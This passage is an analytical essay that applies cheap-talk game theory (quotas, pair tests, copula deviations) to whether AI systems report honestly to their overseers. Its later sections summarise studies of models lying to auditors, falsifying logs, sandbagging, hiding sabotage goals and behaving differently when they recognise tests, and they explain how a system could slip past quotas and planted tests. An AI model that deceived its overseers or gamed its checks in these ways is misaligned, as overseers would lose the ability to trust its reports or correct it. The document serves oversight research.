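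Barton allows that equilibria of this kind can still serve as an upper limit on what slightly different senders could achieve. One can also read them as approximate equilibria, in which the sender accepts tiny losses. Barton finds that reading less satisfying, because the sender's small departures from self-interest must then depend on the facts in just the right way. That seems a fair objection to Jain's result for state-independent payoffs. The theorem is correct, but a receiver who relies on it must count on the sender to break ties in favour of the truth.

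#### Replies and repairs

Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) anticipated this argument with a result about an influential model of cheap talk about facts with several dimensions. As Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, every informative equilibrium of that model disappears if the receiver is slightly unsure about the sender's preferences, which still do not depend on the facts.

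Steg and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in a model where the receiver knows the sender's preferences exactly and those preferences depend slightly on the state. With two states, some informative equilibria survive, and one of them always gives the sender approximately her best cheap-talk payoff. However, these equilibria do not survive every small change in her preferences.

In the broker's best one-shot equilibrium, the client buys A only half the time when she recommends it, which leaves her indifferent between recommending A and B. Suppose her preference for A is proportionally slightly stronger when A is the better fund. The client can then adjust how often he buys A so that she is indifferent when B is better and strictly prefers to recommend A when A is better, and the equilibrium survives. If her preference for A is instead slightly stronger when B is better, no such adjustment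 works and the only equilibrium is babbling.

*Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) considers a receiver who has a little private information about the state. According to Steg and colleagues, an informative equilibrium that is best for the sender survives this private information exactly when some message reveals a state completely, as the broker's recommendation of B does.

Barton draws on these papers for two ways to repair an equilibrium that depends on indifference. The first is to give the sender a stake in the facts. The second is to give the receiver some information of his own, so that his response to a message is related to the truth. In the quota example, giving the sender a bonus of 0.02 for each good item the receiver approves would be enough. Her private preference for one day over another is worth at most 0.02, so she would then gain nothing from any swap.

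The stake has to reward the right pairing, and good intentions do not guarantee this. According to *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, communication can break down when the sender cares slightly about the receiver's welfare or dislikes lying.

### Checking the order of the messages

When states persist, the receiver can check the order of the messages as well as how often each one appears. Suppose three items in four have the same quality as the one before. Among 100 honest reports, about 74 of the 99 neighbouring pairs will match. A sender who reports coin tosses instead will say "good" about as often as an honest sender, but only about 50 of her pairs will match, so a receiver who counts matching pairs will nearly always catch her.

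Jain gives an example in which a test on pairs gives the receiver a higher payoff than any quota could. The state is low or high and stays the same from one period to the next with probability 2/3, so each state occurs half the time. The receiver has five actions. The table lists the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_0$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
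| Low | 1, 4 | 4, 2 | 0, ½ | 3, −2 | 0, −8 |
| High | 2, −8 | −1, −2 | 0, ½ | 3, 2 | 0, 4 |

In odd periods, the sender reports the state honestly, and the receiver chooses $a_1$ after "low" and $a_4$ after "high". In even periods, the sender must repeat her previous message. The receiver is then only 2/3 sure of the state, so he chooses the more cautious $a_2$ after "low" and $a_3$ after "high". If she fails to repeat a message, he ignores her messages and plays $a_0$ from then on, which gives her nothing.

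| What the sender does | Odd periods | Even periods | Average | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly, then repeats | 1/2 | 8/3 | 19/12 | – |
| Swaps "low" and "high", then repeats | 1 | 11/6 | 17/12 | No |
| Always says "low" | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | Not by the pair test |
| Swaps, then reports the new state | 1 | 7/2 | 9/4 | Only by the pair test |

The last row shows the sender's payoffs if nobody noticed her false reports. A receiver who only counted messages would not notice them, because the sender says "low" and "high" equally often, and she would then prefer false reporting to honesty. A receiver who compares each message with the one before it catches her quickly. To avoid being caught, she has to continue the false report in the even period, where she loses more than she gained in the odd one. She therefore reports honestly and averages 19/12, about 1.58. The receiver gets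 4 in odd periods and 2/3 in even ones, an average of 7/3.

Jain also proves that simple quotas cannot give the receiver more than 2. Suppose one message left his belief $p$ that the state is high below 1/4, so that he chose $a_1$. Since $p$ averages 1/2, the other message must make him think the high state is more likely, and he responds to it with $a_0$, $a_3$ or $a_4$. The sender gets 1 more from $a_1$ in the high state than in the low one, while her payoff from the other three actions doesn't depend on the state. She would therefore gain 1 each time she swapped the two messages so that he played $a_1$ in a high state instead of a low one. So under a quota, no message can push $p$ below 1/4. When $p$ is at least 1/4, his best action earns him at most $4p$, and since $p$ averages 1/2, he gets at most 2.

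### Reporting honestly on invented facts

One kind of false report passes every test on messages. The sender invents a sequence of facts that follows the same statistical law as the real one and reports honestly on the invented sequence, as in Renault and colleagues' converse. The counts, pairs and runs in her reports therefore look like those in truthful ones. She can still choose how the invented facts relate to the real ones.

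In the approval example, the opposed sender's best invention is a mirror image, in which every good item is bad and every bad item is good. If only 30 percent of the items are good, an exact mirror image would contain 70 percent good items, which is too many. She instead treats every good item as bad and 3/7 of the bad items as good, which gives the expected 30 percent.

If quality persists, the invented qualities have to persist too. In the approval example, nature either keeps the last item's quality or draws a new one, so the sender can draw a new invented quality whenever nature draws a real one and otherwise keep the previous invented quality. She can't detect a new draw that gives the same quality as before, so when the real quality doesn't change, she has to decide at random whether to treat the period as a new draw, using the probability that one occurred given no change. The invented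 sequence then has runs of the usual length.

Jain calls these *copula deviations*, after the statistical term for a joint distribution whose separate parts are fixed. Let $c(s,s')$ be the probability that the real state is $s$ while the invented one is $s'$. Both must occur with the long-run frequencies $\mu$:

$$\sum_{s'}c(s,s')=\mu(s),\qquad \sum_{s}c(s,s')=\mu(s').$$

If $\nu(s',a)$ is the probability that honest play produces state $s'$ together with action $a$, the deviation produces

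$$\tilde\nu(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\frac{c(s,s')}{\mu(s')}\,\nu(s',a).$$

Jain's Proposition 1 states that every uniform equilibrium payoff must come from an outcome where the receiver's actions are best for him given what he has learned and no copula deviation raises the sender's payoff. This rules out any approval for the opposed sender, as Renault and colleagues' theorem did for a salesman with the same payoffs. No analysis of her messages can give the receiver reason to trust her unless he also has some independent information about the items.

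In Jain's five-action example, swapping "low" and "high" throughout is also a copula deviation. No test could detect it, but no test is needed because the swap lowers the sender's payoff from 19/12 to 17/12.

The proposition's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Reporting an invented sequence can only weaken or scramble the link between messages and facts. The sender who likes moderate actions would want to report more accurately than planned, which an invented sequence doesn't allow. If states are independent across periods, the receiver cannot detect that deviation either, so the stricter partial-commitment conditions apply. In Renault and colleagues' model, where the sender reports states and sees the receiver's actions, robustness to copula deviations is enough.

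When the state changes in other ways, the order of the messages can expose some false reports that would go unnoticed under Jain's assumption about the states. Suppose a project moves from design to construction to sale, then a new project starts, and each stage lasts a random time. An adviser who swaps "construction" and "sale" still names each stage a third of the time, but she reports the sale before construction in every project, so the receiver can tell from the reports alone that something is wrong.

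Economists have studied such tests mainly in related settings. Juan Escobar and Juuso Toikka showed in 2013 that players whose private information follows a Markov chain can reach efficient outcomes, using what Lin and Liu describe as a quota-like construction. Each player's payoff in their model depends only on that player's own information, so the result does not directly apply to a receiver who needs to know the sender's information. Jain cites that paper and *Keeping your story straight*, a 2025 working paper by Johannes Hörner, Xiaosheng Mu and Nicolas Vieille, as a starting point for tests on how often longer strings of messages occur. Jain leaves open exactly which payoffs such tests can support when the sender gets no feedback.

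Even then, some false reports would go undetected. An adviser who always names the stage after the current one reports design, construction and sale in the right order and for the right lengths of time. A receiver could study her messages for years and find nothing wrong, but he would see that they were false if he visited the site once.

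## Judging whether an AI system would report honestly to its overseer

Developers often ask AI systems to report on their own work. For example, a coding system finishes a task and reports whether the result has a problem. An *overseer*, the person or team responsible for the system, then decides whether to use the result. In the game, the system is the sender, the overseer is the receiver, and the state is whether the work is sound or flawed. The system does not see what the overseer does with its report. The overseer can test the system before release and check some of its work afterwards, but may be unable to check every report. If the overseer checks nothing and their interests differ, the two are like the broker and client who never learn anything from each other. Jain proposes message quotas for such a broker and client.

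Suppose the system completes 1,000 tasks and 20 percent of its work is flawed. As in the approval example, the overseer gains 1 by using sound work, loses 3 by using flawed work and gets 0 if he sends the work back. He sets a quota of 200 problem reports per 1,000 tasks. If the system is honest, he earns about 800, compared with 200 if he used all the work unread.

### What the system wants

The quota fixes the number of warnings, but the system chooses which tasks get them. Whether it can be trusted with that choice depends on the swap test, which asks if it would gain by flagging a sound task and passing a flawed one instead. Three systems with different aims could all send exactly 200 warnings:

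| What the system wants | Flawed tasks it flags | Flawed tasks the overseer uses | Overseer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, especially of sound work | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Approval of anything (flags at random) | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Approval of the flawed work | 0 | 200 | 0 |

A system whose only goal is approval is the indifferent sender of the previous section. It can flag tasks at random without lowering its own payoff, which leaves the overseer worse off than if he had used everything unread. If the system's goal is instead to get the harmful items approved, it is the opposed sender and will use all 200 warnings on sound work.

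An overseer can judge what a human sender wants from how the sender is paid. An AI system has no pay scheme, so the closest equivalent is what its training rewarded, but a system can come to want something that merely accompanied the reward. It may also have no stable aims. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" for any pattern in a system that favours actions the system believes will lead to some result, and points out that a system can have a motivation without having a coherent long-term goal.

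### Later periods and memory

A quota restrains a sender only if she cares about the approvals she would later lose by reporting falsely. For a block of 100 items, the sender in the approval example needed a discount factor of about 0.996. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several things that a trained system might care about. The system might want a high reward on the current episode, which is the task or conversation that training scores as a unit. It might instead want training to reinforce each separate action, or want to be deployed regardless of its reward.

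If a system cares only about the current episode or action, and each report ends an episode, it plays one-shot cheap talk every time, even if it sends thousands of reports. The developer can change this by making episodes longer. If the system reviews 100 tasks in one session and training scores it on all of them together, an early false report uses up an approval that the system still cares about.

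A system that cares only about staying deployed may be very patient, but it is again an indifferent sender. It has a reason to send about 200 warnings per 1,000 tasks, because an honest system would send about that many, but it has no reason to attach them to the flawed tasks.

Memory matters less, because under a quota an honest sender only has to describe the item in front of her. A system that starts every task with no record of earlier ones can therefore still report honestly. It also cannot use up its favourable reports early, as Jain's think tank was tempted to do, because it does not know how much of the block has passed. However, if an arrangement requires the sender to babble after the receiver breaks an agreement, the system would need a record of what he did.

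### Many copies at once

A developer can run 1,000 copies of a system at once, each on a different task, and apply one quota to all their reports. Jackson and Sonnenschein's argument for linking decisions does not require the decisions to be sequential, so reports from many copies might replace a long relationship with one system.

Copies of an AI system can report honestly to their overseer if each copy values approval of the others' work as much as approval of its own. If every copy has the approval sender's payoffs, a copy that calls its flawed work sound gains 1, as before, but loses an approval worth 3/2 on average. It loses that approval immediately, so the copies do not have to be patient.

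If each copy cares only about its own task, the quota fails. When the other 999 copies are honest, a copy that calls its flawed work sound is one of about 801 claimants for 800 places, so the overseer will almost certainly approve its work. He almost certainly won't if it admits the flaw. Every copy with flawed work faces the same choice, so all 1,000 claim that their work is sound and the reports carry no information. A copy that expects the others to do this will still claim that its work is sound, since an 80 percent chance of approval is better than almost none.

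Identical copies of a system may not share an aim. If the system's aim is reward on its own episode, each copy's aim is reward on a different episode. Scoring the whole batch together during training might give the copies a common interest, but the overseer would have to establish that it did.

Copies that work at the same time also face the same difficulties. Suppose a faulty tool raises the share of flawed tasks to 40 percent on one day in five, and the share is 15 percent on other days, which keeps the average at 20 percent. If 1,000 tasks were independent, the number of flawed ones would differ from the expected 200 by about 10 on average. With the faulty tool, about 150 are flawed on a good day and 400 on a bad one, so the average difference is 80, or 8 percentage points. Running 10,000 copies does not reduce this error, because they all work under the same day's conditions. To bring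 it down to 1 percentage point, the overseer would need blocks that cover about 64 days. Using many copies can therefore make up for a system's lack of patience, but the overseer still has to wait for conditions to average out.

### Whether the overseer can bind himself

The overseer can write the quota into the software that releases the system's work, which removes his temptation to override it. This is easier for him than for an investor or a patient who decides in private.

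The system also has to believe that the rule is real. The approval sender told the truth only if she was at least two-thirds sure that the receiver was keeping to the quota. A system usually learns about such a rule from its instructions, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that models can be suspicious of claims presented this way.

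### When the problem rate changes

The quota of 200 is right only while 20 percent of tasks are flawed. That share can change when the developer updates the system or when users bring harder tasks. The system also does the work it reports on, so it partly determines the share. Jain's model excludes this because nature alone determines the state.

Suppose the share of tasks that warrant a warning rises to 30 percent. An honest system sends 300 warnings per 1,000 tasks, and the overseer ignores 100 of them, even though they are all true. He earns 400, but would have earned 700 by acting on all 300. If the share reaches 40 percent, he earns nothing.

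A cap of 800 approvals would not help. At a problem rate of 30 percent, only 700 tasks are sound, so a patient system whose payoff rises with approvals would report 100 flawed tasks as sound to reach the cap. The overseer would use the same 100 flawed tasks as under the exact quota, without being warned about them.

The overseer might instead adjust the quota to the reports. If the rate were still 20 percent, an honest system would almost never send 300 warnings, so 300 warnings from a system that wants approvals are good evidence that the rate has risen. But if he always responds to extra warnings by approving less in the next block, the system has a reason to stop at 200. If he approves more after a block with few warnings, it has a reason to report fewer problems than it finds.

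An occasional audit avoids both problems. In a random sample of 100 finished tasks, he will find about 30 flawed ones instead of 20, give or take four or five, so he will usually notice the change.

### Rare disasters and unequal stakes

Quotas are least useful for the problems that matter most. Suppose the overseer expects one grave problem per block of 1,000 tasks, such as a change that would expose customers' data. If these problems are independent, the number $X$ in a block approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

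| Grave problems in a block | None | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 37% | 37% | 26% |

The number differs from the expected one by

$$E\,|X-1| \;=\; \frac{2}{e} \;\approx\; 0.74$$

on average. Chance therefore puts it off by about three quarters of its expected value, compared with 5 percent for the 200 ordinary problems. If the overseer acted on only one grave warning per block, he would ignore 37 percent of the true ones in the long run.

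The overseer also learns little from a single block without grave warnings. An honest system sends none in 37 percent of blocks, so a system that hides the only grave problem in a block looks normal. If it hid every grave problem, five silent blocks in a row would expose it, because an honest system would be silent for that long less than 1 percent of the time. If it hid only half of them, the overseer would need about 16 blocks to distinguish the shortfall from chance, and by then the system would have hidden about eight grave problems.

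Stakes also vary among ordinary tasks, and a sender like Sobel's can be truthful about small matters and lie about a large one. The overseer could set a separate quota for each level of stakes, but smaller groups are less predictable. Dividing 1,000 tasks into ten equal groups raises the number of honest reports he has to override from about 10 to about 32. The groups with the highest stakes will probably be too small for a quota, so he has to check that work himself.

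### Language models as senders

Everything so far assumes that the system pursues some payoff. In experiments, language models often don't behave like the senders in the theory, at least in a single encounter.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its own bias (how far it wanted the receiver's action to exceed that number) and the payoff rule, then sent one message. The researchers collected 39,569 responses with biases from 0 to 0.12.

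With a bias of 0.12, even the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, in effect "low" and "high". But the models tended to state the exact number plus their bias. On a scale where babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1, their messages averaged 0.82, excluding one model that often broke the required format, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, rather than to be honest, made hardly any difference.

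The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the true numbers, which allowed it to correct for the bias. An overseer may not have that feedback.

Some of the models could play strategically. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models have the ability but don't use it unless asked. Another possible explanation for their honesty is that a payoff formula in a prompt doesn't give a model a real incentive. In that case, a model's honesty in this experiment would not predict what it would do when it had a real stake in the decision.

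In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five model agents play six standard games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose what to do. Agents broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke its word 62 percent of the time in a game where some agent has to volunteer and give up some of its reward.

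Some models changed their behaviour as they gained experience. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round but only 6 percent in the second. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's share of broken announcements rose from 10 percent to more than 33 percent. Repetition can therefore affect a model that can read the history. But these agents announced their own future actions and saw every announcement, action and payoff after each round, so they could soon check whether an announcement was true.

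These two experiments and the studies of training and testing below do not examine repeated reporting without feedback, so they do not show whether a quota would make a language model more honest.

### Training systems to admit what they did

A developer can change what the system gains from an honest report instead of relying on a long relationship. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After each answer, the model wrote a second output, a *confession*, which listed the instructions it should have followed and stated whether it had followed them. A separate judge model scored the confession for honesty alone, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer. If the model cheated and then admitted it, it kept any reward the cheating had earned and received another for the admission.

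This removes the conflict of interest during training, because the model no longer loses anything by admitting a violation. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess averaged 4.4 percent. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If so, the model failed to confess to more than 4.4 percent of its violations.

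*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a fallible judge might be good enough. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so cheating earns it more. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that has cheated can show exactly how it did so, and if the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing honestly is the better choice.

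To test this, OpenAI trained both the answers and the confessions against the same weak judge, on writing tasks with strict word counts. The model learned to trick the judge by writing false word counts beside its sentences. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all its failures.

The argument is weaker when the system reports that nothing is wrong. A judge can easily confirm a fault that the system points out, but would have to search all of the work to confirm that it has none. The overseer also worries most about false reports that nothing is wrong.

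Barak and colleagues describe other gaps. In one test, the model learned that scoring above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. A model might also confess honestly to one kind of misconduct when asked but not mention a kind that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, which a quota or a better incentive would not fix either.

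The conflict of interest can return in deployment. An overseer who reads a confession may correct the work or withdraw the system. If the system cares about either outcome, it has a reason to hide its faults.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained a similar habit with only 770 examples, in which GPT-4.1 answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective they told it to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they were far more expensive.

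When asked directly, the original model never admitted to a hidden objective. The retrained model nearly always did, and it rarely claimed to have one when it had none. The F1 score for direct questioning, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. The habit of admitting factual mistakes had spread to secret objectives, even when the model was explicitly told not to reveal them.

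The retrained model still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before, so the training changed its reports but not its behavior. These objectives were written in its instructions, and it might be less able to report an aim it had acquired in training and never seen in words.

### Systems that recognise tests

An overseer usually relies on tests to estimate how often a system reports honestly. These estimates mislead him if the system can tell a test from real work.

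*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

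The models may have improved partly because they recognised the tests. The share of cases in which o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent after the training. It rose further, from 2.0 to 20.6 percent, during a separate training run that aimed only at greater capability. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions became more frequent when researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' reasoning, and less frequent when they added such thoughts.

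OpenAI also measured deception in conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, where the training reduced it from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI used a different method for this measurement and warns against comparing it directly with the other results. Even so, an overseer who expected 0.4 percent in every setting would greatly underestimate deception in this one.

Tests also deter lying less when the system can recognise them. At a discount factor of 0.95, the approval sender is honest if the receiver checks 5.3 percent of her reports. Suppose an overseer uses planted test tasks as his checks, and the system recognises four in five of them. It can be honest on those and lie whenever a task looks real. For 5.3 percent of the tasks that look real to be tests, the overseer would have to plant tests in about 22 percent of all tasks. He can avoid this by auditing real work and choosing which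 reports to audit after the system has sent them.

In the joint study, researchers also created something like the opposed sender by training o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The model then took more covert actions, even in tasks unrelated to that goal. The training against deception largely suppressed the goal, but further probing still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it.

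Later models show related behaviour. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 but still submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes.

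In March 2026, OpenAI published examples of models reasoning about who might be checking them. In one test, a version of o3 from before its safety training privately filled in a survey that would help decide what it could do in a later deployment. It then had to send a copy of its answers to a safety board that could refuse the upgrade. The model reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, but then considered the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. It was working out what the receiver could observe, as a sender in the theory would.

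In another test, the model could avoid penalties by falsifying logs. Before safety training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for the version OpenAI released. Visible reasoning about outside oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

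### Incentives and habits

A system might report honestly because it expects to gain from it, or because training has made honest reporting a habit. Quotas and lost trust encourage honesty only through the system's expectations. If its parameters stay fixed during deployment, a quota it does not know about or never considers cannot change its reports.

Training can instil honesty without requiring the system to care about the future. Suppose a false report earns 1 in training if the grader misses it and a penalty of $P$ if he notices it, while an honest admission earns 0. If the grader notices a share $d$ of false reports, training favours honesty when

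$$dP \ge 1-d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d \ge \frac{1}{1+P}.$$

With a penalty of 9, the overseer has to notice one false report in ten. The formula has no discount factor because training favours whatever earns more on average. But training may produce a system that reports honestly only when its inputs suggest that someone is grading it.

Højmark and colleagues tested for this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented articles and other documents. One copy learned that graders reward completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the work.

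Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results for two versions of o3, taken from earlier and later in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: believed grader rewards completion | Broke promise: believed grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

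The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would be rewarded. In terms of the swap test, it resembles the system that merely likes approval, whose warnings under a quota may have nothing to do with the facts. Højmark and colleagues warn that such honesty could disappear if the model realised nobody was monitoring it.

Other models behaved more as if honesty were a habit. GPT-4.1 kept admitting its hidden objectives after Li and colleagues told it not to, and the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment revealed almost everything even when told to maximise their own payoff. These studies differ in models, tasks and stakes, so the same system could be honest by habit in a simple question-and-answer exchange but decide strategically whether to be honest in a long task where it has something to lose.

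An overseer can look for the difference in his own system by keeping the facts the same and changing what the system believes will follow from its report. If its reports change, he should assume that they will also change when the system thinks nobody is checking, and rely on audits chosen after it has reported. If its reports stay honest, a quota would add little and could make him ignore true warnings. He should repeat the test after each update, because habits can weaken. In the joint study, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 percent after further capability training.
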